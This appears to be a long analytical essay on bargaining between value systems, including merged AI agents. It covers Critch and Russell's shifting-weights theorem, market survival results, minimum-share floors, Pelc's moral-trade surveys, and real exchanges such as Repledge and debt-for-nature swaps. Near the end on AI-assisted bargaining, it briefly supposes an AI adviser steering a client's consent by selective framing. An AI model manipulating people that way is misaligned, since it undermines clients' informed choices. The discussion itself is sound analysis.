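Two value systems can have equal shares at the time of a deal and very unequal shares a century later. How much each one keeps depends partly on how well its supporters predict events and how much they care about the distant future. The usual argument for merging value systems into a weighted sum assumes that the parties agree about all the probabilities, but parties with different values will often disagree about probabilities too.

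### The locked safe

Dai gave a case in which a difference in beliefs is enough to prevent a merger. Two AIs find an alien object that looks like a safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try the lock the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 units and the best alternative use of $1 at 2 units. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they started with different beliefs, or priors.

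If the AIs stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from its guess, so each pays the dollar. If they merge into an agent that averages their beliefs, that agent gives each combination a 45 per cent chance. It expects only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units from a guess, so it spends both dollars on something else. Both AIs can predict this, and each expects to lose 0.7 units by merging, so they refuse to merge.

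At most one of the combinations can be right, so at least one of the AIs is about to waste its dollar. An outsider might therefore side with the merged agent, but both AIs have to consent to the merger, and neither thinks it is the one making the mistake.

### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out how a joint agent should act when its founders have different beliefs. They proved that the agent's policy is Pareto-optimal only if, at every step, it chooses the action that maximises

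*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂.

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the parties' starting weights. *E*₁ is the first party's expected utility from the action, calculated with that party's own beliefs. *P*₁ is the probability that the first party's prior assigned to everything the agent has observed so far. *E*₂ and *P*₂ are the same quantities for the second party.

The agent therefore never averages the two sets of beliefs. In Dai's case, it would judge each AI's guess by that AI's own beliefs, so it could try both combinations, as the two AIs would have done separately. Over time, it also gives more weight to whichever party's prior better predicted what it has seen.

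The proof uses an imaginary coin. Heads means that the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and tails means the same for Bob. The agent never sees the coin, but observations that fit Alice's beliefs better than Bob's make heads more likely, so the agent gives more weight to her utility. Critch and Russell showed that every Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy for some weighting of the coin. If Alice and Bob have identical beliefs, no observation favours either of them and the weights stay fixed, which is Harsanyi's result.

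In their main example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will either halve a cake or give all of it to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, because each is 90% sure the cake will be the colour that favours them. Both therefore prefer this policy, which is a bet on the colour. A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour, and outside that range the same person always gets everything. If a robot that follows the theorem starts with equal weights and sees a red cake,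 for example, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's and the robot gives her the cake.

The effect compounds with each observation. Suppose the robot will instead divide some resources after three independent observations, each nine times as likely on Alice's beliefs as on Bob's. Weights that started equal then become 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1 in Alice's favor. Bob's share of the resources depends on the shape of the two utility functions. In the table, logarithmic values are saturating values for which each doubling of resources adds the same amount.

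| Observations, all favouring Alice | Weights | Bob's share, linear values | Bob's share, square-root values | Bob's share, logarithmic values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | Any share is equally good | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 0% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 0% | 0.0002% | 0.14% |

Three observations in Bob's favour would make the weights equal again, but they wouldn't restore anything the robot had already used for Alice.

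Luck can shift the weights just as skill can. Suppose each observation is a fair coin toss, so that Alice and Bob are equally wrong. After a hundred tosses, a 55 to 45 split would be quite ordinary, but it would make the weights about 3.5 billion to 1.

None of these observations is evidence about whose values are better, though the agent might think otherwise. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Critch (2017) considers a person whose mind works roughly like this, with several outlooks that each combine beliefs and values. As the evidence favoured one outlook, that person might feel that they were finding the answer to a moral question. An observer of a merged AI could likewise mistake the settling of an old bet for moral progress.

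### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob must both know which policy they are giving the agent. Their priors must be common knowledge, meaning each knows what the other believes, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. They must still disagree after taking each other's opinions into account. The agent must remember everything it observes and be able to choose at random between policies at the start.

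The condition about priors is hard to meet. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should want to learn from him before she bets against him. Critch suggests she might accept a lower starting weight in return for his information. The parties may also misreport their beliefs to get better terms, or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal.

Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement, because an agent that ignored Bob would meet it. Critch argues that parties who don't accept shifting weights leave mutual gains unclaimed. But he measures those gains by each party's own beliefs, and in a bet the two parties' expectations can't both be right.

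Critch and Russell point out that the parties must also keep to the contract once they know who has won. A party whose weight has fallen to 1 in 730 has little reason to keep to it if it still has an army. The theorem is therefore most relevant to a complete merger, in which the founders have handed over everything and can't take it back.

### The same drift in markets

Parties that stay separate can diverge in much the same way. Economists call markets complete when people can trade claims on every possible event at every future date, such as a claim that pays out only if a certain harvest fails. Real markets are far from complete, but they may come closer if AI agents make unusual contracts very cheap to negotiate.

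*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes an economy in which one of two events happens in each period. All the traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient. Each divides their investments between the two events in proportion to how likely they think each one is. If Alice puts 90 per cent of her investments on the event that happens and Bob puts 10 per cent of his on it, her wealth grows ninefold relative to his. The weights in a merged agent change by the same rule. If just one trader has correct beliefs, that trader eventually owns almost everything.

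Small errors take much longer to matter. Suppose each event has a 50 per cent chance, and that Alice knows this while Bob puts the chance of one of them at 55 per cent. The median ratio of her wealth to his would be only about 1.7 to 1 after 100 periods, but about 150 to 1 after 1,000.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that in a similar economy where some traders have correct expectations, only those traders survive among the equally patient, meaning that their consumption doesn't dwindle to nothing. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any Pareto-optimal allocation, where patience and beliefs entirely determine who survives. According to their survey, Blume and Easley (2007), *Market Competition and Selection*, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives when markets are complete.

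Economists measure patience with a discount factor. Someone with a factor of 0.99 values a benefit in the next period at 99 per cent of the same benefit now. Suppose two parties have logarithmic utility, hold the same beliefs and begin with equal consumption, but one has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.95. After 100 periods, the more patient party consumes about 62 times as much as the other, since (0.99/0.95)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 62. After 200 periods, it consumes about 3,800 times as much.

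A large head start only delays this. If the less patient party began with 99 times as much consumption, it would lose its lead after about 111 periods. How negotiators divide the resources at the start has no effect on who survives in the very long run.

In 1928, the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey predicted a society with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed this for an economy in which nobody can borrow and nothing changes over time. The most patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, contrast this with the economist Truman Bewley's result for complete markets, where people can borrow and sell their future income. There, the consumption of everyone but the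 most patient household falls to zero. Becker's other households do better only because they keep their wages, so they would also be left with nothing if machines made human labour worthless.

Patience can also make up for bad predictions. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, which is the logarithm of the discount factor minus a measure of how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Only traders with the highest index can survive. If an event has a 50 per cent chance, a trader with a discount factor of 0.99 who thinks the chance is 60 per cent has an index of about −0.03. A trader who knows the true chance but has a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of about −0.05 and eventually vanishes.

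Moral views often include a judgment about how much the present matters compared with the future. Someone who mainly wants to help people alive today has good reason to trade resources next century for more resources now, as in Forethought's example of groups that discount the future differently. Each such trade benefits both sides, but after enough of them, the people who cared most about the present have no say in what happens later.

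### When the result fails

When markets are incomplete, traders with correct beliefs can lose out to traders with mistaken ones. Blume and Easley describe traders who are irrationally optimistic about an asset and drive up its price. Traders with correct beliefs see that investing will bring them little, so they consume more now and save less. This is the right choice by their own standards, but it causes them to disappear eventually, while the optimists remain. Incomplete markets therefore don't necessarily protect diversity, and may only change which traders disappear.

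The results for complete markets also assume a limit on total resources. Blume and Easley note that the conclusions still hold if resources grow slowly, but may fail if growth is too fast. A civilisation spreading rapidly through space might not meet this condition, at least until it ran out of new galaxies to settle.

Becker's result is also less reliable when the economy starts out of balance. If time moves in discrete steps, capital can keep changing hands, and Mitra and Sorger cite an example in which even the most patient household's capital repeatedly falls to zero. They proved that when time is continuous, the most patient household owns all the capital from some date onwards.

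Traders can also learn, and if Alice and Bob both revise their beliefs to match the evidence, they stop betting against each other. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the standard model to traders who rely partly on the market consensus, and finds conditions under which different beliefs can last. Lasting differences may improve everyone's predictions, because when traders have opposite biases, the average of their beliefs can be more accurate than any single trader's belief. An economy that ends up with a single owner loses that advantage.

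AI advisers might reduce the drift caused by beliefs by giving everyone the same good forecasts, but they wouldn't remove the drift caused by patience unless they also changed what people care about.

### Did the losers get what they chose?

A natural reply is that nobody has wronged the losers. They accepted the terms, and they either had already got what they wanted or would have got it if events had gone differently.

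This argument is quite convincing when the parties differ in patience. Suppose the two parties with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 begin with equal wealth instead of equal consumption. With logarithmic utility, each spends a fixed fraction of its wealth each period, 1 per cent for the patient party and 5 per cent for the impatient one. The impatient party therefore consumes five times as much at first. The patient party catches up after about 39 periods and consumes about 12 times as much by period 100. The impatient party has had the early consumption it preferred, and a rule that stopped it from trading would have made it worse off by its own standards.

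The reply is weaker for beliefs, because the loser may have got nothing in return. Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet gives one person 30 and the other 0, while halving the cake would have given them a total of 40. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because they disagree about a fact. If both thought that red and green were equally likely, each would expect 15 from the bet and would prefer to share.

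Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, use the philosopher Philippe Mongin's term "spurious unanimity" for agreement of this kind. In one of their examples, everyone in a town votes to renovate the pedestrian mall. Half the residents want more tourists and expect the work to attract them. The other half want a pleasanter town centre and expect no increase in visitors. They all know that half of them will be disappointed. Blume and colleagues accept that patience and attitudes to risk may be beyond dispute, but they treat beliefs differently, because people who are wrong make choices that they would reject if they knew the truth.

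People whose share shrinks after a deal may never realise why. Blume and colleagues simulated an economy in which two types of people insure each other against changes in income. One type correctly believes that two states of the world are equally likely, while the other puts the chance of one state at 55 per cent. Over 100 periods, the second type's average consumption falls from 0.493 to 0.432 of the total. The harm is equivalent to a permanent cut in consumption of about 6.5 per cent. After 50 periods of losses, these people still think they have just been unlucky. They expect to recover and eventually to own everything, so they have no reason to ask for new terms.

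Risky trades raise another problem when the parties are value systems rather than individuals. The people who make the bets may be long dead when the losses become serious. Their successors may hold the same values and have better judgment, but they inherit a share reduced by bets they didn't make. A person's consent to a risky trade is a good reason to let that person bear the loss, but it seems a much weaker reason to let everyone who later shares their ideals bear it too.

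### Floors under each party's share

One way to preserve several value systems is to guarantee each a minimum share. Suppose Alice and Bob have linear values and are betting one unit of resources on the colour of the cake, with the same beliefs as before. If they bet everything, each expects 0.9. If each is guaranteed at least 0.1, each expects 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With a minimum of 0.2, each expects 0.74.

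By their own estimates, Alice and Bob each expect 0.08 less with the lower floor. Somebody who knows that the colour is effectively a coin toss would expect no loss, since each can expect 0.5 with or without the floor. If Alice and Bob had saturating values, the floor would help them on average.

Floors can do harm in other cases. If one party uses resources badly because it misunderstands the world, a floor permanently leaves those resources in its hands. A floor can also prevent useful trades. For example, a party that cares mostly about the present could no longer sell all its claims on next century's resources.

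Blume and colleagues estimated these costs and benefits for financial markets. They argued that a regulator can't be expected to know the truth when traders don't, so they compared rules by how the worst-off people fared under the least favourable combination of beliefs. With a true probability of 50 per cent and traders' beliefs anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent, limiting borrowing to two years' average income was worth as much as a permanent 2.7 per cent rise in consumption. When the true probability could also be anywhere in that range, the gain was about 20 per cent. A tax on trades helped less because it only slows people's losses, whereas a borrowing limit caps them.

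Unrestricted markets still did better than a market in which people could trade only a safe bond when all beliefs were within one percentage point of the truth, because people could insure themselves more fully. The best borrowing limit in the simulation was 36 per cent of a year's income, slightly more than the 33 per cent that people needed to borrow for insurance. These figures come from a simple model with two types of people, so they are a poor guide to how large a floor should be, but they suggest that a floor can stop ruinous bets and leave most of the useful trade in place.

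The way a value system's minimum share is guaranteed matters. If others top up a party's share whenever it loses, that party can gamble and leave them to cover its losses. A rule against pledging the last tenth of its resources avoids this, but an impatient party could still spend that tenth. To prevent that, the party might have to hold the tenth in a trust that pays out only the income, as many universities do with their endowments.

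A floor can also protect different kinds of diversity, depending on who controls the resources. If a merged agent has instructions to use at least 10 per cent of resources for each founder's values, the outcomes will stay varied, but one agent will make all the decisions. If each party controls its own 10 per cent, it can also change its plans or correct a mistake.

Getting the parties to agree to a floor may be difficult, because each is confident of winning and so sees the floor mainly as a benefit to the other. Alice and Bob would both choose 0.9 over 0.82. They would accept a floor only if they doubted their own judgment or valued diversity enough to settle for 0.82.

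### Values that put everything into growth

In the market models, parties increase their share by delaying consumption. Carlsmith (2025) considers an extreme version of this problem in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, asking whether parties that value only growth would outcompete parties that want to use resources for something else.

One reason to think shares wouldn't change after a deal is the strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith takes from Paul Christiano. A utilitarian can gather resources in the same way as a paperclip maximiser and use them differently at the end. But this may not work against what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, which favour consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. An agent with these values might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, and a utilitarian who copied it would have nothing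 left to use.

Bargaining doesn't solve this problem. Two ordinary rivals in a wasteful race can both gain from an agreement to slow down, but an agent that values the burning itself has no reason to sign one. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require limits on this kind of competition, though he worries that whoever enforced them could become a tyrant or halt progress.

The danger depends on how easily a party can defend what it already has. One commenter on the talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that defenders would have the advantage in space. On that view, doing nothing about such agents would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. A later, more hopeful talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, suggests that competition after advanced AI might favour friendship, play and curiosity. A critic replied that it probably wouldn't,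 partly because an AI that gains more chips can run more copies of itself and use them to acquire further resources.

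## Survey experiments and real exchanges on moral questions

In the models so far, people accept a deal on a moral question much as they would any other deal, if the terms are good enough. Real people might refuse anyway, because they distrust their opponents or think it is wrong to bargain over principles. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, tested this in 2024 with two survey experiments on Americans, with predictions registered in advance.

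### Pelc's two experiments

In the first study, 2,244 people each imagined having $100 to give to a political cause, either their party or their side of the dispute over reproductive rights, with half assigned to each. In the scenario, someone called Taylor was about to give $100 to the opposite side, and a mutual friend suggested that both give the money to a charity instead. The respondent had picked the charity from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. Ord imagines almost exactly this deal between Rebecca and Christopher, who disagree about gun control. When the money was for a party, 86.2 per cent accepted, compared with 73 per cent when it was for a campaign on reproductive rights.

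Pelc found these figures surprisingly high and designed the second study to make the deal less appealing. It ran from 1 to 4 November 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign, and included 2,139 people, all of whom called themselves Democrats or Republicans. The money would go to public parks, a cause Pelc expected few people to feel strongly about. The opponent, Alex, was either a moderate or a strongly committed supporter of the other party. About 83 per cent of participants still accepted the deal.

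Strong partisans were less willing than moderates to accept the deal (78 per cent against 88). Acceptance was almost the same whether Alex was a moderate (82 per cent) or strongly committed (83 per cent). Pelc had expected a committed opponent to make the deal more attractive, unless people disliked dealing with such an opponent. Pelc suggests that these two effects cancelled out.

Pelc's own equations suggest a simpler explanation. Suppose your score rises by *g* for each dollar given to your party, falls by *g* for each dollar given to the other party, and rises by *a* for each dollar given to the parks. If you and Alex each give $100 to your own parties, the gifts cancel out and you score 0. If you both give the money to the parks instead, you score 200*a*. Neither score depends on Alex's feelings, so the equations give you no reason to prefer a committed opponent.

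Your own feelings affect how tempted you are to cheat. Whatever Alex does, your $100 is worth 100*g* to you if it goes to your party and 100*a* if it goes to the parks. Anyone who would have given to their party without the deal must have a *g* larger than *a*, so they would do better by breaking it. If *g* is 2 and *a* is 0.5, you score 100 if you both keep the deal, 250 if only you break it and −150 if only Alex does. If *g* were 0.6 instead, you would score −10 if only Alex cheated. Strong partisans have good reason to be wary because they lose more when the other side cheats.

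Distrust was also the most common specific worry in the first study, where respondents chose one main reason to think twice about the deal.

| Main reservation | Party donations | Reproductive-rights donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
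| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Pelc concludes that practical worries outweigh moral ones. This is clearly true for party donations, but the gap is much smaller for reproductive rights, where the two moral objections together (29 per cent) were more common than distrust.

Pelc's paper is an early draft, and its introduction doesn't always match its results. The introduction describes significant differences in openness to these deals, with conservatives less open and consequentialists more open. But the first study found no link with left-right ideology and only weak evidence about consequentialists, and the second found no link with moral reasoning. The evidence on religion is somewhat firmer. In the second study, atheists were more willing to trade, and believers were less willing the more their religion mattered to them.

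### Why some trades offend people

Before seeing the offer in the first study, half of the respondents read a short description of logrolling, in which members of Congress agree to vote for each other's bills. The other half read about the steps a bill goes through. The description of logrolling made people less willing to accept the offer, and the effect was larger than the difference between men and women. Pelc had expected the description to make moral trade seem normal.

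One possible reason is that people dislike logrolling and came to see their own deal as logrolling. Pelc also connects the result to research on sacred values, which people refuse to weigh against ordinary goods. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, distinguished taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against an ordinary one, from tragic trade-offs, which set two sacred values against each other. A hospital manager faces a taboo trade-off when weighing a child's life against the budget, and a tragic one when only one of two children can be saved. People thought better of a manager who took a long time over the tragic choice, but worse of one who took a long time over the taboo choice, even if the manager finally saved the child.

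The form of an offer seems to matter as well as its size. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about possible peace deals. Among people who regarded the disputed issues as sacred, adding money to a deal increased their anger. They were less angry when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

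Ord's trades mostly resemble the second kind of deal. Paul changes his diet and Victoria gives to the poor, so each gets a moral benefit for a moral concession. Pelc's respondents also chose between a political cause and a charity. If Taylor had offered them $100 to keep for themselves, many more might have refused.

Pelc reports that the description of logrolling put off people who judge acts mainly by duties and rules, but had no effect on those who judge acts mainly by results. This fits the idea of sacred values, but the evidence is weak because the results-focused group was small, and the margin of error is wide enough that the effect on them could have been just as large.

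### How much a "yes" tells us

Nobody in either study had to give up any money to agree. People may also have agreed because it seemed generous, especially when refusing meant denying $100 to a children's hospital.

Some people may also have preferred the charity all along. In Pelc's model, anyone whose *a* is larger than their *g* would give to the parks whatever Alex did. They would accept the deal, but their donation would not be a concession. Neither study had a comparison group that chose between the political cause and the charity without a deal, so the figures of 73 to 86 per cent don't separate people willing to trade from people who would have given to the charity anyway. Ord's problem of counterfactual trust therefore arises even within the survey.

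The lower figure for reproductive rights is probably more informative than the overall level of support. Both versions offered the children's hospital, so a general liking for hospitals can't easily explain the 13-point gap. People seem more reluctant to trade when the issue matters more to them morally.

### Does trading change the traders?

The second study also tested whether a deal makes opponents like each other more. Half of the respondents went through the imaginary trade and learned that the other side had agreed. They then said whether the other party had some valid points, and whether they would like to do a $15 online task with someone like Alex. The other half answered these questions before hearing about the trade. People who had completed the trade were slightly friendlier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

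Pelc is more hopeful in a newer version of the paper, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*. Its abstract suggests that moral trade may itself reduce polarisation by making people more tolerant. The abstract describes the same two experiments but gives no figures for this effect. Pelc presented this version at a Nuffield College workshop of the same name in February 2026. Neither version appears in Pelc's online list of published articles.

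A single imaginary deal is a poor test of Ord's idea that people come to care about what they repeatedly do. In Ord's example, Paul eats vegetarian food for a year, while Pelc's respondents only clicked on an answer. The experiment also measured feelings towards opponents, and people can grow to like their opponents more without agreeing with them more.

### Repledge and vote swapping

Eric Zolt, a tax law professor in Los Angeles, and two colleagues had tried to set up a real exchange of this kind. They planned a website called Repledge, where supporters of opposing candidates could send their money to charity instead. In 2012, Zolt first asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, to approve the plan. The FEC voted on two draft answers and couldn't agree on either.

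The FEC approved the plan three years later, and its *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015) explains how the site would have worked. Members would pledge money to a candidate during a drive of one or two weeks and name a charity. If supporters of candidate X pledged $1,000 and supporters of candidate Y pledged $700, then $1,400 would go to the members' charities and the remaining $300 to candidate X. A payment company would put a hold on each member's card, and nobody could withdraw a pledge. The FEC decided that a pledge was only a conditional promise, so it didn't yet count as a political contribution.

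The card hold would have dealt with the worry that Pelc's respondents raised most often, but it would not have revealed what people would otherwise have done with their money. Suppose a supporter of Y had always meant to give $100 to a food bank. She could pledge it to Y and name the food bank as her charity. If someone matched her pledge, the food bank would still get her $100 and candidate X would lose $100. Her only risk would be that nobody matched it and the money went to Y. In the FEC's example, members matched every pledge to Y, so she would have lost only the fee of about 1 per cent.

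Repledge also didn't need its members to agree on a charity, because each could choose a different one. Both sides would have kept their values and some control over where the money went.

The site never ran. Pelc reports that it lacked funds and that its founder put the cost at $2 million, mostly for a system to take card payments. That is less than a thousandth of the $2.75 billion the two parties raised in the 2024 presidential race. The failure is weak evidence of how many donors would have used the site, since no donor had much reason to pay for a service that would benefit all of them. Pelc thinks the site would cost far less to build today.

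Voters have swapped votes on a similar principle. Before the US presidential election of 2000, websites paired supporters of Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, in closely fought states with supporters of the Democrat Al Gore in safe states. Each promised to vote for the other's candidate. Nader would get the same number of votes nationally, while Gore would gain votes where they could decide the result. Because the ballot is secret, neither voter could check what the other had done. The deal also ended on election day, so neither had future swaps to lose by cheating. California's secretary of state threatened one site with prosecution, and it closed. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution protects such swaps.

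### Debt-for-nature swaps

In a debt-for-nature swap, a country promises to protect its environment in return for debt relief. The first took place in Bolivia in July 1987. According to USAID, the US government's aid agency, the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount of about 85 per cent and agreed to cancel it. In return, Bolivia promised the strongest legal protection for the Beni Biosphere Reserve and some protection for another 3.7 million acres around it.

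Conservation International could cancel the debt at once, but Bolivia's side of the deal would take years, so the charity had little left to withhold after the cancellation. Two years later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Bolivia Blazes Trail ... to Where?* reported that loggers in the largest part of the new zone had cut down 4,900 mahogany trees in 1988, compared with about 2,500 in 1987. The government had let seven lumber companies into that forest two months before it signed the deal. It required them to replant, but they had not planted any trees.

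The Los Angeles Times' *Debt Swapping Furthers Conservation Cause in Forests* was more favorable and credited the deal with paying for a major expansion of the reserve. Both reports could be accurate, since a government can declare land protected and still fail to control what happens there.

About 25,000 Indigenous people lived in and around the forest. The head of forestry for the charity in Bolivia admitted that the charity had not met them before making the deal. Leaders of one group, the Moxos, wanted 500,000 acres that their people would own together, but Conservation International sided with the lumber companies and proposed scattered plots instead. The Christian Science Monitor's *Indians Seek Revision Of Debt-for-Nature Swap* later reported that Indigenous protesters were marching to the capital to demand a complete restructuring of the plan for the forest. Many of them wanted to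 preserve the forest as much as the charity did. The Indigenous people lost out because the two parties to the deal had bargained over land they lived on.

Dryden (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, counted 169 of these swaps in 45 countries between 1987 and 2025, but describes their effectiveness as poorly understood. The swaps have become much larger. Finance for Development Lab's *A Trickle to a Stream* (2025) puts the debt refinanced through recent swaps at $6.8 billion by 2024, with $2.1 billion raised for development, nature and the climate.

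Some later deals give the lender more continuing influence. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* describes a trust fund that the Nature Conservancy, a US charity, set up in 2015. The fund lent Seychelles $15.2 million to buy back older debt, and the country pledged to protect 30 per cent of its seas. Seychelles therefore still owed money to an organisation that cared about the pledge, whereas Bolivia's debt had been cancelled. But the deal cut Seychelles' debt by only $1.4 million and committed the country to spend $5.6 million on marine conservation.

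Outsiders often can't tell whether the parties have kept their promises. Debt Justice's *Debt-for-nature swaps reduce debt seven times less than debt restructurings* looked at eight swaps of commercial debt completed between 2021 and 2024 and found that the full details of four were not public.

### Paying for forests

Norway's payments for the Amazon avoid Bolivia's problem because they come after the results. In 2008, Norway promised Brazil up to $1 billion, to be paid as deforestation fell. The money went into the Amazon Fund, which Brazil's national development bank uses to finance conservation projects. Pelc sees this as a moral trade between parties who both value the rainforest but differ in how much they would give up for it. Norway is rich enough to put a high price on the forest, while Brazil has to weigh it against economic development.

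If deforestation rose, Norway could stop paying and keep the rest of its money. It stopped paying in 2019, after a new Brazilian government dissolved the committees that ran the fund. The fund started work again in 2023, after another change of government. Norway had no way to make Brazil continue the deal when Brazil's leaders no longer wanted to.

Paying for results also doesn't show that the payments caused them. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon had already fallen by more than half between 2004 and 2008, before the fund began. Some of the forest that Norway paid for might have survived anyway.

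The same problem was easier to see in a small Bolivian scheme described in *Fresh Tracks in the Forest*. The organisation Natura gave farmers a beehive for every 10 hectares of forest they agreed to protect. A hive and the accompanying training were worth about $70, while a single hectare of farmland could earn up to $100 a year even without irrigation. Farmers mostly enrolled steep land they had no plans to clear, and one admitted that he wouldn't have cut down any of the trees he was being rewarded for keeping. Natura had not yet built a reliable system to check whether farmers kept their promises, but even a perfect one would have made little difference.

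Some farmers preferred hives to cash because cash would have made their neighbours suspect that someone was trying to buy the forest. As with sacred values, the form of the payment changed what people thought the deal meant.

The scheme also offers some evidence about whether trade improves relations. Bargaining over the payments began to reduce long-standing bitterness between the upstream village of Santa Rosa and its downstream neighbour, Los Negros. But the scheme caused serious conflict within Santa Rosa, because people without land, who had no part in the deal, got nothing and objected to contracts that recognised other people's claims to the forest.

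### What this means for AI-assisted bargaining

Pelc's surveys are fairly good evidence that most Americans don't find a small trade with a political opponent unthinkable. If AI agents could find partners and handle the payments cheaply, enough people might agree to such trades to make a service like Repledge worth trying.

Better enforcement might persuade some of those who refused, but acceptance was already high enough to limit the gain. For party donations, 27 per cent named distrust as their main worry, but only about 14 per cent did not accept the deal. Nearly half of the distrustful group, at a minimum, must have accepted it anyway. A perfectly reliable contract could have raised acceptance by at most 14 percentage points for party donations and 27 points for reproductive rights.

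The surveys are much weaker evidence about larger bargains. Both sides gave up the same amount, $100, and could give to their parties again the next day. Handing all of one's resources to a successor is very different, as is a deal in which one side is much stronger. The answers of Americans in an election year also don't show how people elsewhere would respond, or what anyone would accept after months of discussion with an AI adviser.

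An adviser would also have to choose how to describe each deal. In Pelc's first study, a few sentences about Congress changed people's willingness to trade. An AI steering its client toward agreement could mention the children's hospital and leave out the comparison with politicians, while one steering toward refusal could do the opposite. A client's consent would be better evidence of their values if they gave the same answer after hearing both descriptions.

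## Historical data on trade and the convergence of values

Pelc's respondents each made one imaginary deal, and it barely changed how they felt about the other party. Countries have dealt with each other for much longer, and since 1981 researchers for the World Values Survey have asked people in many of them the same questions about family, religion and morality. Overall, answers from different countries have become less alike as world trade has grown, which is the opposite of what we would expect if trade led people to want the same things.

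### Forty years of survey answers

The survey had seven rounds between 1981 and 2022. About 406,000 people answered in the 76 countries that took part more than once, and 40 questions about values appeared in every round. Answers diverged between countries on two measures. Countries' average answers became more varied for 27 of the 40 questions, and countries' answers also moved further from the world median.

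Countries moved apart most on questions about personal freedom. Variation between countries rose by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality can be justified, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. When interviewers first asked about obedience, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis called it an important quality in a child. By the latest round, the figures were 18 per cent in Australia and 49 per cent in Pakistan.

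Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Forethought can therefore be right that many countries have moved towards liberal values, even though the world has not converged on them. Everyday manners may follow a similar pattern. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, reports that norms have generally loosened while differences between societies have lasted.

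Countries with similar incomes have had similar values throughout the past 40 years, but growing richer doesn't seem to lead every country to the same values. In Europe, richer countries tend to have values further from the world median, while in Asia and Africa there is no clear link. Neighbouring countries have become more alike compared with distant ones, and the statistical link between geographic distance and difference in values roughly doubled over the period. Countries with similar religions also tend to have similar values. A country's score on a globalisation index did not predict how unusual its values were.

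Most of the divergence happened in the earlier rounds. Among 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no clear change after that. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, rising in some and falling in others.

These figures show the combined effect of everything that happened in those decades, including wars, new governments and rising incomes. Trade could have made countries' values more similar while something stronger made them diverge.

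### Do trading partners grow more alike?

Bonikowski (2020), in *Cross-national interaction and cultural similarity*, found that countries have more similar cultures when they trade more with each other and belong to more of the same international organisations. This could be because trade spreads values, or because people find it easier to trade with those who already share theirs. Countries that once belonged to the same empire also tended to be more similar, and empires spread their customs by conquest as well as by commerce.

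To get closer to the cause, *Product-based cultural change* (Maystre, Olivier and colleagues, 2013) compares each pair of countries with itself at an earlier date. It covers 416 pairs drawn from 31 countries, using surveys from around 1990 and around 2000. Its measure of cultural distance is the chance that two people picked at random, one from each country, answer a question differently, averaged over 30 questions. If 60 per cent of people in one country and 30 per cent in the other say yes, that chance is 1 − (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 54 per cent.

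The average chance of disagreement was 53 per cent for two people from different countries and 48 per cent for two people from the same country, so most of the world's disagreement also exists within single countries. Over the decade, the average distance between countries fell by half a percentage point, about a quarter of the standard deviation, which measures how much pairs of countries typically differ from the average.

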